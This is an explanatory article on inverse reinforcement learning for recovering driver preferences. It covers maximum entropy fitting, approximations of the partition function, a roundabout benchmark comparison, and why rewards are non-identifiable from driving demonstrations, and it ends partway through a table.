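# Limits of inverse reinforcement learning for recovering driver preferences

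## How a reward function is fitted to driving data

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from a record of what they did. In driving research, the record is a set of trajectories, meaning the positions and speeds of cars at short intervals. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives higher scores to stretches of driving the person prefers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL instead infers the reward function from the behaviour, assuming that the driver was already collecting roughly as much reward as the situation allowed.

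### The vocabulary

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), gives the standard definitions of the basic terms, which come from reinforcement learning. The state is the situation at one moment, including where the driver's car and nearby vehicles are, how fast they are moving and how the road runs. An action is what the driver does with the pedals and the wheel. A policy maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, so it completely describes how somebody drives. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For a car, they include the physics of tyres and brakes as well as other people's reactions, such as whether a gap opens when a driver starts to move over. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. A driver who maximises reward cares about the total over the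 whole drive, and so may brake early, losing some speed now, to avoid a harder stop later.

The usual way to build a reward for driving is from features and weights. A feature is a measured property of a drive. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, use among others the average squared difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, the average squared acceleration (a stand-in for discomfort), and the average of $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the smallest distance to the other car over the next second if both hold their speed. That last number is close to 1 when the cars nearly touch and close to 0 when there is plenty of room. Each feature gets a weight, and the reward is the weighted sum

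$$R(\xi) = w^\top f(\xi) = w_1 f_1(\xi) + w_2 f_2(\xi) + \dots$$

where $\xi$ stands for a drive. The researcher chooses the features. Everything the method learns about the driver has to fit into the weights.

### Why not copy the driver's actions?

Behaviour cloning is a simpler way to get human-like driving. It trains a regression to predict the driver's action from each recorded state. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, report that carmakers and their suppliers use it widely, since they can gather the large datasets it needs. Its best-known weakness is that errors compound. A small mistake takes the car into a state slightly unlike those in the data, where the regression is less accurate, so the next mistake is larger.

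Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between cloning a policy and IRL with a robot that has to cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. A cloned policy might consist of turning right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the expert never visited. IRL might instead yield a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which a planner can apply anywhere on the map. According to *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021), even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the dynamics, can make a copied policy unusable without changing the preferences behind it. This argument applies to the driver's true reward, though, and a reward estimated from a hundred drives on one road may not carry over nearly as well.

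One could also write the reward by hand. Arora and Doshi try this for a car merging onto a congested freeway, with +1 for actions that bring its speed closer to that of the car it must follow and −1 for actions that do the opposite. The merging car then matches speeds, but the reward doesn't make it keep a safe distance behind the car ahead or stop it from squeezing in too close to the next one. Each omission needs a new term that must be balanced against the others, whereas recorded merges already contain that balance in some form.

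Two further uses involve individual drivers. Huang, Lv and Wu (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior in Highway Scenario using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit separate weights to each driver so that a car's planner can match its owner's style. (Commercial personalisation, as Hu and colleagues describe it, mostly stops at a few presets such as "Sport" and "Eco".) Huang, Lv and Wu also suggest using the method for prediction. If a self-driving car has an estimate of what the driver in the next lane wants, it can compute how that driver would respond to a manoeuvre, including one that appears nowhere in the recordings.

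### Where the method came from

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published algorithms for IRL in 2000. According to Arora and Doshi, they also noticed that many reward functions can explain the same observations, including a useless one that assigns zero reward to everything.

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Ng found a way to make progress without settling which reward was the true one. Their algorithm compares the expert with a growing list of computed policies. For each policy it calculates the feature expectation $\mu$, the total of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. It then looks for weights, limited to length 1, under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest possible margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the list and repeats. When the margin falls below a small number $\epsilon$, some mixture or member of the list drives almost like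 the expert as far as the features can tell. Gammelli and colleagues show why that is enough for imitation. If a policy's feature expectation lies within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then for any weights of length at most 1

$$|w^\top \mu - w^\top \mu_{\text{expert}}| \le \|w\| \, \|\mu - \mu_{\text{expert}}\| \le \epsilon$$

so the policy earns nearly as much as the expert under the true reward, whatever that is. The guarantee covers the driving only. The weights that come out at the end may differ from the expert's own, which is harmless for someone who wants a car that drives well and a serious matter for someone who wants to know the driver's preferences. Abbeel and Ng used the method to learn several driving styles in a simulated highway.

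Real drivers are inconsistent, which causes problems for this approach. If no weights make the recorded behaviour strictly best, the margin calculation can return zero for every weight. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues replaced the margin with a probability model in work on predicting taxi drivers' routes. Their method, maximum entropy IRL, has become a common choice for fitting rewards to human driving.

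### Maximum entropy IRL, step by step

Suppose the recorded drives have certain average features: so much lost speed, so much closeness to other cars. Many probability distributions over drives would reproduce those averages. The maximum entropy principle is to choose, among them, the distribution with the largest entropy $-\int p(\xi)\log p(\xi)\,d\xi$, which is the one that commits to nothing beyond the averages. To solve this constrained problem, introduce a multiplier $w_k$ for each feature average and a multiplier $\lambda$ for the requirement that probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(\xi)$ to zero gives $-\log p(\xi) - 1 + \lambda + w^\top f(\xi) = 0$, and hence

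$$p(\xi \mid w) = \frac{e^{w^\top f(\xi)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \int e^{w^\top f(\xi')}\,d\xi'.$$

The multipliers are now the weights of a linear reward, and a drive's probability is proportional to the exponential of its reward. The denominator $Z$, the partition function, sums this exponential over every drive the person could have made from that starting point. A drive whose reward is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely, so drives with somewhat lower reward still happen, but those with much lower reward are very rare. Wu and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor $\beta$, which sets how close the driver comes to perfect optimisation. They fix $\beta$ at 1 because scaling up the weights has the same effect as increasing $\beta$.

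This formula is exact when the current state and action determine the next state. When the next state is partly random, Gammelli and colleagues multiply the formula by the probability of each transition under the dynamics.

Fitting means choosing the weights that make the recorded drives $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_M$ as probable as possible. The average log-likelihood is

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\,w^\top f(\xi_i) - \log Z_i(w)\,\right]$$

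where $Z_i$ runs over the drives that were available in the situation where $\xi_i$ began. The derivative of the first term is just $f(\xi_i)$. The derivative of $\log Z_i$ is $\frac{1}{Z_i}\int f(\xi')\,e^{w^\top f(\xi')}d\xi'$, which is the average of the features under the current model. So

$$\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\left[\,f(\xi_i) - \mathbb{E}_w f\,\right]$$

or demonstrated features minus expected features. If the driver accepted more lost speed than the current weights predict, the weight on lost speed goes up, towards zero or beyond it. The process stops when the model's averages match the driver's. With a linear reward the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so an algorithm that keeps stepping uphill cannot get stuck on a lesser peak.

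For example, a driver who comes up behind a slow car can stay behind it, change lane or drop back. The reward function has two features, lost speed and closeness risk, and the current guess at their weights is −2 and −1 respectively.

| Option | Lost speed | Closeness risk | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.40 | 0.247 | 0.27 |
| Change lane | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.70 | 0.497 | 0.53 |
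| Drop back | 0.8 | 0.08 | −1.68 | 0.186 | 0.20 |

The exponentials sum to $Z$, about 0.93, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the probabilities in the last column. Under these probabilities, the expected lost speed is 0.37 and the expected closeness risk is 0.34. If the driver changes lane, the demonstrated features are (0.1, 0.5), and subtracting the expected values gives a gradient of about (−0.27, +0.16). This driver dislikes lost speed more than the guessed weights implied and minds closeness less. A full step along the gradient moves the weights to about (−2.27, −0.84) and raises the probability of the lane change from 0.53 to 0.59.

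If that one lane change were all the data, the weights would grow without limit, because larger weights always push the lane change's probability closer to 1. If the driver usually changes lane but sometimes stays behind, the algorithm can settle on finite weights. Wu and colleagues also penalize the absolute size of the weights. The penalty is meant to compensate for errors in the choice of features, but it also limits this growth.

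### The sum over every possible drive

$Z$ is quick to compute for three options, but a real driver has vastly more. If the wheel had only five positions and the pedals five settings, and the driver chose afresh ten times a second, five seconds of driving would allow $25^{50}$ sequences of actions, or about $10^{70}$. Actual steering and braking are continuous. The problem is milder for taxi routes, because a route is a chain of road segments and a recursion over the segments can compute the sum. This method fails for traffic. Gammelli and colleagues point out that such recursions need a table whose size grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. Two cars, each with a position in two dimensions, a speed and a heading, make eight quantities, and 100 possible values for each would give $10^{16}$ states.

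Everyone who fits a maximum entropy reward to continuous driving therefore approximates $Z$, and the choice of approximation affects the weights that come out.

Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun's approach of 2012 is a local one, the Laplace approximation. It replaces the reward near the demonstrated drive $\xi_D$ by a quadratic,

$$R(\xi) \approx R(\xi_D) + g^\top(\xi-\xi_D) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\xi-\xi_D)^\top H(\xi-\xi_D)$$

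with $g$ the slope of the reward at the demonstration and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives. The exponential of a quadratic is a Gaussian, and its integral has a closed formula. The cost lies in computing $g$ and inverting $H$, which takes long when the drive is long. There is also an assumption in it, that the demonstration sits near a local peak of the reward. Wu and colleagues doubt that ordinary traffic data satisfy this, particularly before anyone knows which features matter. And the approximation is local in a sense that matters for driving. Around a recorded lane change it gives a fair account of lane changes that start a little sooner or swing a little wider. Staying behind the slow car is a different manoeuvre altogether, and a quadratic fitted to the lane change may be badly wrong about it.

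In 2015, Markus Kuderer and colleagues kept only one term of the sum, the drive with the highest reward under the current weights. The gradient then becomes the demonstrated features minus the features of that drive. This approximation treats the driver as a perfect optimiser and discards information. In the example above, the driver changed lanes, which is also the best option under weights (−2, −1), so the gradient is zero and fitting stops. The gradient would also be zero at (−2, −0.1) and (−2, −3), although the full model gives the lane change a probability of 0.61 in one case and 0.36 in the other. The approximation is also slow, because each update of the weights requires solving a new planning problem for every recorded drive.

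The remaining approach is to generate a manageable set of candidate trajectories for each recorded drive and use them in place of all possible trajectories. $Z$ becomes a sum over the candidates, and the expected features become a weighted average over them, as in the table of three options. The quality of the fit depends on the candidates. Wu and colleagues build theirs in stages. A graph search finds collision-free paths, and a simulated steering controller smooths them into curves a car can follow. The sampler then gives each path a range of speed profiles around the fastest one that respects the limits on acceleration. Where two cars approach the same point, it makes one family of profiles for passing first and another for yielding, so the candidates include both decisions.

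It then thins the candidates so that they spread evenly over the feature space. Without that step, a sampler that produced many near-copies of one manoeuvre would inflate that manoeuvre's share of the sum. In the example, duplicating the "stay" option lowers the probability of changing lane from 0.53 to 0.42, although nothing about the driver has changed.

Huang and colleagues, who use sampled candidates in their highway study, defend this computational shortcut on psychological grounds, arguing that a driver plausibly considers a limited number of plans and picks one. The fit treats any path the sampler leaves out as one the driver could not have taken. For instance, Wu and colleagues' sampler allows only collision-free paths, so the algorithm never compares a recorded drive with a crash, and the fitted weights don't reflect how bad the driver thinks a crash would be.

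### A comparison on two roundabouts

Wu and colleagues compared the three approximations on recordings of real traffic from the INTERACTION dataset. One test used 113 drives through a roundabout with no interaction between cars, 80 for fitting and 33 for testing. It had four features: speed, acceleration along the direction of travel, acceleration across it, and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). The other test used 233 pairs of cars in which one merged into a roundabout where the other was already circulating, 150 for fitting and 83 for testing, and added two features for closeness to the other car. They also tested guided cost learning, a method that Chelsea Finn, Levine and Abbeel published in 2016. It uses no hand-made features. Instead, it trains one neural network for the reward together with another for the policy, and uses the drives the policy generates as samples.

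Error here is the average distance between the recorded drive and the drive that scores highest under the learned reward. For the columns on new roads, Wu and colleagues applied the fitted rewards, without refitting, to places with a different layout.

| Method | Error, free driving (m) | Same, new road | Error, merging (m) | Same, new road | Fitting time, free / merging (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
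| Sampled candidates | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 | 6 / 5 |
| Best drive only | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1800 / 1260 |
| Laplace | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 60 / 90 |
| Neural networks | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 | 40 / 30 |

The clearest result is the difference in time. Sampling took six minutes, while the best-drive method took thirty hours. Sampling is faster because the sampler runs only once, for about a minute, and each later step only reweights stored features.

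The accuracy results favour sampling less consistently than the ranking suggests. In free driving, sampling beat the Laplace approximation by only two centimetres, while the spread across test drives was six centimetres for one method and nine for the other, and the Laplace version reproduced sideways acceleration better. The merging result is more persuasive, because sampling had half the error of either other method and a far smaller spread. One would also expect sampling to help here, since a merging driver chooses between going first and giving way, and neither a single best drive nor a quadratic around the recorded one captures that choice.

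Wu and colleagues also compared the likelihood that each learned reward assigns to the test drives. Sampling gave the highest likelihood on all 33 free drives and on 63 of the 76 merging drives they counted. In free driving, the total log-likelihoods (closer to zero is better) were −239 for sampling, −399 for the best-drive method and −662 for Laplace. In merging, they were −516, −802 and −595, respectively. These figures deserve less weight than the distances because computing a likelihood requires $Z$, which the researchers approximated for all the methods with candidates from their own sampler. Only the sampling method's weights were fitted to do well under that approximation.

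Leaving out the thinning step worsened the log-likelihood in both settings, from −239 to −259 and from −516 to −557, and raised the error in free driving from 0.21 to 0.26 metres. In merging, the error was slightly lower without the step, at 0.067 metres compared with 0.072, but the paper's two figures for the complete method differ by at least as much.

Wu and colleagues name the small training set as a likely cause of the neural networks' large error of 46.7 metres on a new road. Eighty drives is very little data for a method that has to discover its features by itself. The experiment supports the view that a few sensible features help a lot when data are scarce. Even so, the sampled reward's error in free driving more than tripled on the new road, though it barely changed in merging. All drivers also share a single set of weights, so the result describes an average over the people in the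 recordings and may not match any one of them.

A better approximation of $Z$ makes the fit faster and more accurate, but it doesn't settle whether the fitted weights are the driver's own preferences. Three difficulties remain, which also appear in Hu and colleagues' account of IRL for driving. First, the reward is ambiguous, since different reward functions can explain the same drives equally well. Second, fitting requires a lot of data, because weights fitted to too few drives reflect the peculiarities of those drives and do worse on others. Third, even a reward function that predicts well may be hard to interpret, in which case an engineer can learn little from its weights about what the driver cares about.

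## Working out what demonstrations can reveal about a driver

Recording more drives reduces only some of the uncertainty about a driver's reward function. If a weight is uncertain because only eighty drives went into the fit, another eight hundred will help. But if two reward functions give the same probability to every drive the person could have made on a road, more drives on that road cannot distinguish them. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. It depends on the road, the features and the assumed model of how the driver chooses. A researcher knows all of these before recording anyone, so it makes sense to work out what the demonstrations could reveal before collecting them.

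### Three drivers who behave identically

The driver stuck behind a slow car in the earlier example could stay, change lane or drop back. Across those three options the two features obey an exact relation,

$$\text{closeness risk} = 0.56 - 0.6 \times \text{lost speed},$$

so whatever saves time also brings the cars closer, as it often does in traffic. Writing $\ell$ for lost speed, the reward becomes

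$$R = w_1 \ell + w_2(0.56 - 0.6\,\ell) = (w_1 - 0.6\,w_2)\,\ell + 0.56\,w_2.$$

The last term is the same for all three options and cancels in the division by $Z$. The probabilities therefore depend on the weights only through $w_1 - 0.6\,w_2$, which is −1.4 for the example's weights of (−2, −1), and also for (−1.4, 0) and (0, 2.33). Weights of (−2, −1) describe a cautious driver, who dislikes both delay and risk. A driver with weights (−1.4, 0) doesn't care about risk, and one with (0, 2.33) doesn't care about delay and enjoys being close to other cars. All three have the choice probabilities calculated earlier, including 0.53 for the lane change, so even a million recordings of each driver wouldn't tell them apart.

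The fitting algorithm gives no warning of this. After one recorded lane change, it moved the weights from (−2, −1) to about (−2.27, −0.84), which seems to show that the driver minds closeness less than the initial guess implied. But keeping the closeness weight at −1 and moving the other to −2.37 would have fitted equally well. With these options, every gradient is a multiple of (−1, 0.6), so the algorithm never moves in the direction (0.6, 1), along which the three drivers differ. The driver it recovers therefore depends on its starting point. If a large set of recordings shows the probabilities above, a fit that starts at (−2, −1) stays there, while one that starts at (0, 0) ends at about (−1.03, 0.62), a mild risk-seeker. A small penalty on the absolute size of the weights, like the one Wu and colleagues use, would lead to (−1.4, 0) from any starting point. Those weights describe a driver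 indifferent to risk, but nothing in the recordings would support that indifference.

### Checking the curvature before recording anyone

With six features instead of two, such relations are harder to spot by eye, but they show up in the curvature of the log-likelihood. The demonstrated features in the gradient don't depend on the weights, so a second differentiation leaves only the change in the expected features, which is a covariance:

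$$-\nabla^2 L(w) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{Cov}_{i,w}(f).$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}_{i,w}(f)$ is the covariance matrix of the features over the candidate trajectories in situation $i$, with each candidate weighted by its probability. In a direction $v$ in the space of weights, the curvature is

$$-v^\top \nabla^2 L(w)\,v = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{Var}_{i,w}(v^\top f).$$

A variance is zero only if $v^\top f$ has the same value for every candidate. When that holds in every recorded situation, moving the weights along $v$ adds the same amount to the reward of all the candidates in a situation and changes no probability. The likelihood is flat along $v$, and more of the same data only adds more zeros to the sum. For the three options and the weights (−2, −1), the matrix is

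$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.090 & -0.054 \\ -0.054 & 0.032 \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying it by (0.6, 1) gives zero, up to rounding.

The check needs candidate trajectories but no driver data. Every candidate has a nonzero probability under the exponential formula, so whether a direction is flat doesn't depend on the weights, and a researcher can treat all candidates as equally likely. The researcher chooses the scenes to record, generates candidates for each, puts the features on comparable scales, computes their covariance within each scene, averages the matrices and looks for eigenvalues at or near zero. Computing the covariance within each scene matters because pooling candidates from dry and wet roads would make rain look like a feature that varies among a driver's options, when drivers can't choose the weather.

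If the check finds a flat direction, recording a scene with different options can help. Suppose a larger gap is coming up, so the driver can also wait briefly and then change lane, with lost speed 0.25 and closeness risk 0.10. This option breaks the relation between the features. The cautious driver picks it with probability 0.37, the one indifferent to risk with 0.30 and the risk-seeker with 0.17. The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ rises from zero to about 0.016 (the largest is 0.077). After $M$ recorded choices, the standard error of the weights along the direction for $\lambda$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{M\lambda}$, which is 0.8 for 100 choices and 0.5 for 240. The weights of the cautious and the indifferent driver are 1.17 apart, so 100 choices would hardly be enough to tell them apart, but a few hundred probably would be.

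A good result on this check doesn't guarantee that the recovered preferences are correct. The covariance depends on which manoeuvres the sampler includes, and including one that no real driver considers will make the data look more informative than they are. The check also gives no information about a feature that the researcher left out.

### Ambiguities that come with any reward

Some ambiguities come from the way rewards add up over a drive. They would remain even if the scenes were well chosen and every situation had its own reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function leave behaviour unchanged. They consider a finite set of states and actions and a drive that goes on indefinitely, with reward $n$ steps ahead weighted by $\gamma^n$, where $\gamma$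 is a discount factor just below 1.

The best-known example of a reward that fits any driver is the all-zero reward, $R(s,a,s') = 0$, if fitting only requires that the driver never does anything suboptimal under that reward. The all-zero reward makes all ways of driving equally good, so even crawling along the hard shoulder is optimal.

Rescaling multiplies the reward $R$ by a positive constant $c$. If one driver scores a saved minute as 2 and a near miss as −10, and another scores them as 4 and −20, both rank all drives in the same order.

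Adding a constant, $R' = R + c$, is just as hard to detect. Suppose a driver enjoys driving and gains a reward of 1 every second. If all the candidates last five seconds, each gains 5 and the choice between them stays the same. The same is true of anything the candidates in a scene have in common, such as the weather or the speed limit, so recordings of someone driving in the rain don't show whether they mind rain. The constant does matter if the candidates differ in duration, because a bonus every second favours the longer ones.

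Potential shaping is less obvious. It uses a function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Let $\Phi$ be 1 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere, with $\gamma = 0.9$. This adds a reward of 0.9 for moving into the left lane, a loss of 0.1 for each further step there and a loss of 1 for moving out. A driver who moves in, stays for one step and moves out gets a discounted total of $0.9 - 0.09 - 0.81 = 0$ from these additions. A driver who never leaves also gets 0, because the discounted losses from staying add up to 0.9. The reward functions with and without these additions therefore produce the same driving, although only the first describes someone who loves moving into the left lane.

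Over $n$ steps, shaping changes the total by $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$. The final-state term vanishes over an endless drive, but it remains in a recording of a few seconds, where a driver who finishes in the left lane keeps the bonus. Fitting a model to short recordings can therefore distinguish $R$ from $R'$, but only under the assumption that the driver cares about nothing after the recording ends. A weight on being in the left lane might reflect a preference for that lane or an expectation of getting ahead faster later.

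Another ambiguity arises when the same action can have several outcomes, because behaviour depends only on the average reward $\mathbb{E}[R(s,a,S')]$ over the next state $S'$. Suppose a driver pulls into a tight gap, and there is a 20% chance that the person behind has to brake hard. One reward function gives −5 if that person brakes hard and 0 otherwise. Another gives −1 for pulling in, whatever happens next. Both average −1, so behaviour doesn't show whether the driver dislikes making someone brake hard or dislikes squeezing in. The two reward functions would predict different driving in a place where people give way less often.

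Finally, the reward may take any value in situations that the recordings don't include. For example, recordings of motorway driving contain no information about how the driver feels about level crossings.

### What unlimited demonstrations settle

How much of this ambiguity survives with unlimited data depends on whether the driver is taken to be optimal or noisily rational. Skalse and colleagues prove that an optimal driver's policy reveals which actions are best in each state and nothing else. Precisely, $R'$ is indistinguishable from $R$ when there is a function $\Psi$ of the state such that, for every state and action,

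$$\mathbb{E}[R'(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under $R$. One can pick any $\Psi$ at all, give the best actions whatever reward makes the two sides equal, and give the others anything lower. A person who always changes lane may find staying behind slightly worse or unbearable. The theorem also assumes that the driver sometimes uses each of the equally good actions. This rules out the all-zero reward for anyone who avoids some action, since under that reward they would have no reason to avoid it.

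A noisily rational driver reveals more, because the frequency of a mistake indicates its cost. In the exponential model

$$\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \beta\,[\,Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\,]$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$, $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the driver can expect after taking it, and $\beta$ sets how consistently the driver picks the better option. In the three-option example, the log of 0.53/0.27 is about 0.7, which is the difference in reward between changing lane and staying. With $\beta$ known, the ambiguities that remain are potential shaping, moving reward between outcomes of the same action, and situations that no sequence of actions could reach.

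| Change to the reward | Optimal driver | Noisily rational driver, $\beta$ known |
|---|---|---|
| Set everything to zero | Fits only if the driver uses every action | Fits only if the driver chooses at random |
| Multiply by a positive number | Still fits | Doesn't fit |
| Add a constant to every step | Still fits | Still fits |
| Potential shaping | Still fits | Still fits |
| Move reward between outcomes, same average | Still fits | Still fits |
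| Make inferior actions even worse | Still fits | Doesn't fit |
| Change situations within reach that an optimal driver avoids | Still fits, unless going there becomes attractive | Doesn't fit in general |
| Change situations out of reach | Still fits | Still fits |

The results in the right-hand column are more encouraging in theory than in practice. Larger weights have the same effect as a larger $\beta$, and nobody measures $\beta$ separately, so large weights may mean that the driver cares a lot or only that the driver is consistent. The claim about avoided situations also relies on unlimited data. A noisily rational driver will eventually try everything, including steering into the barrier, but if the crash has a reward 20 units below the alternative, it happens about once for every 485 million times the driver takes the alternative. In a real dataset, the driver's dislike of crashing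 is therefore about as hard to detect as it would be if the driver were optimal. All the additional information comes from assuming that the frequency of a mistake reflects how much reward it loses, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this is rarely quite true of people.

These theorems allow the reward to be any function. A researcher who restricts the reward to six features has already excluded most of the alternatives. The left-lane bonus, for instance, is a problem for the fit only if some combination of those features can express it, and in that case the curvature check will detect it.

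### How economists pin the reward down

Economists also commonly commit to a few features when they study the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. They study people who make repeated decisions with later consequences, such as when to trade in a car. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the usual model in economics leads to the same exponential formula as maximum entropy IRL. Economists justify the formula differently, by assuming that the driver always picks the best option, but partly for reasons the researcher doesn't observe, such as glare or a crying child, so the choices look random from outside.

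With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|S||A|$ rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they supply only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers, one too few per state. That gap corresponds to the freedom to choose $\Phi(s)$. Economists usually take the discount factor and the dynamics as known, then close the gap with one of several assumptions, which they call normalisations. Usually they assume they know the reward of one action in every state, typically zero, and call it the anchor action. For a driver, this might be keeping lane and speed. They can instead assume that the reward averages zero in every state under a known policy, or that it follows a formula with few enough parameters, such as one built from features and weights.

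Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous". If it is wrong, the model still fits perfectly, but the rewards are wrong and predictions for new conditions may be too. For example, keeping lane behind a lorry that throws up spray is unpleasant. If the researcher sets the reward for doing so to zero, the estimated rewards for other actions shift to compensate, perhaps by including a bonus for changing lane. Rawat and Rust also give an extreme case in which the reward for an action is simply the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This reproduces the behaviour exactly and satisfies every condition for optimality. For a driver who slows down near schools, however, such a reward represents only a preference for braking there and omits the reason for it, which is the presence of children.

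An anchor is most believable when people can quit what they are doing. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people reading serialised fiction. Readers who stop get nothing more from the story, so zero is a natural value for quitting. A driver in the middle of a motorway has no comparable option.

Some predictions are possible without identifying the driver's exact reward function. Suppose a toll lowers the reward for using the left lane by a known amount, while the road and the other drivers stay the same. All reward functions that differ only by potential shaping then give the same predicted response, because the shaping terms still cancel. If the dynamics change, the predictions may differ, so observing the driver in environments with sufficiently different dynamics can reduce the ambiguity.

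### Preference or mistake?

So far we have assumed that we know how the driver makes choices, apart from the amount of noise. Without that assumption, the driver's preferences are much harder to recover. A person who follows the car ahead too closely may like being close, or may dislike it and misjudge how long it takes to stop. The recordings would be the same in both cases, but a car built to satisfy this person should follow closely in the first case and leave more room in the second.

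Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, state this in general form. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which contains all of the person's biases and turns any reward function into a policy. We can observe only the policy $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because a planner may ignore the reward and always return $\pi$. Recordings of a driver are compatible with a person who has no preferences and drives by fixed habit, and with one who wants, at each moment, exactly the action taken. For any sensible account $(p, R)$ of the driver, there is also an opposite one in which the driver hates everything that $R$ rewards but plans so perversely that they get it anyway. Even knowing the policy completely, in every environment, doesn't exclude any of these.

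Armstrong and Mindermann also derive a lower bound on the worst-case damage, using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues. Regret is the reward a policy misses compared with the best policy. Whatever policy a machine adopts on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

Preferring the simplest explanation favours the absurd ones and can't separate a sensible reward from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair $(p, R)$. Any pair that fits already contains the policy, since applying $p$ to $R$ produces it. Once the policy is given, the habit account takes only a few more lines of code, so it is nearly as short as any explanation can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward also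 takes very little code. A sensible account needs more, because it has to specify where and how badly the driver misjudges things. They prove the results about the absurd explanations and the reversed pair, given a programming language in which the steps are short. They conjecture that sensible accounts are more complex, and support this with evidence such as the disagreement between cultures, and within one person over time, about what counts as rational.

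Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge each other's motives and mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions about what others plausibly want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, would resolve the remaining ambiguity. Noisy rationality is one such assumption, but it is too strong because real biases are systematic. Simplicity is too weak on its own.

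A different reply is to learn the planner separately. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the impossibility results concern learning the reward and the planner together from a single stream of behaviour. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn them in two steps and ran into considerable practical difficulties. An experimenter could offer drivers a prize for a fast lap in a simulator, where the goal is known, and measure their errors. Applying the result to the road still assumes that drivers make the same errors there, but the experimenter could at least look for reasons to doubt that.

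The argument shows that driving recordings alone aren't enough to distinguish a driver's preferences from the driver's errors. A fitted weight on closeness can be interpreted as a preference only if one also accepts the model of choice used to fit it.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

Recovering the one true reward is often unnecessary. Skalse and colleagues state that ambiguity in a data source is harmless for a given use if all reward functions that produce the same data also lead to the same result in that use. Demonstrations from an optimal or noisily rational driver meet this condition when they are used to compute the best policy for the same environment. All three drivers in the example rate changing lane as the best of the three options, so a car that picks the best option will change lane whichever driver's reward function the fit returned.

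This reply is sound for much of what engineers do with IRL, but it fails once the options change. If waiting for the larger gap is also an option, the cautious driver's reward favours waiting, while the other two rewards favour going at once.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a way to decide in such cases. Most methods take an arbitrary reward function from those that fit and act as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli keep the whole set $\mathcal{R}$ of remaining candidates and choose

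$$x^* \in \arg\min_{x}\;\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\;\mathcal{L}(r, x)$$

where $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from deploying $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. What one deploys may be a policy, a numerical prediction or a reward function. In the last case the robust choice is a kind of centre of the set, and may lie outside it, so the safest reward to use can be one that the data have ruled out. The worst-case loss that remains measures how uninformative the data are for the purpose at hand. If it is too high, the remedy is more data or a weaker guarantee.

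In a simulated example, Alice travels along a three-lane road past objects that she values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The task is to predict how much more reward she gets from always steering right than from always steering left. The true answer is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the remaining reward functions allow anything from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust prediction is the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82, whereas a prediction from a reward function picked arbitrarily from those remaining could be wrong by 1.64. The guarantee is modest, because the range includes both positive and negative values and so doesn't establish which way Alice would rather steer.

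The same rule applies to the driver who can wait for a larger gap. The table shows how much less reward each choice gives than the best option, for the three drivers and for a fourth, very cautious one with weights (−3.2, −3), who is also indistinguishable from them on the original three options. Each driver loses at least 0.70 by staying behind or dropping back.

| Choice | Cautious | Indifferent to risk | Risk-seeking | Very cautious |
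|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change lane now | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Wait, then change | 0 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0 |

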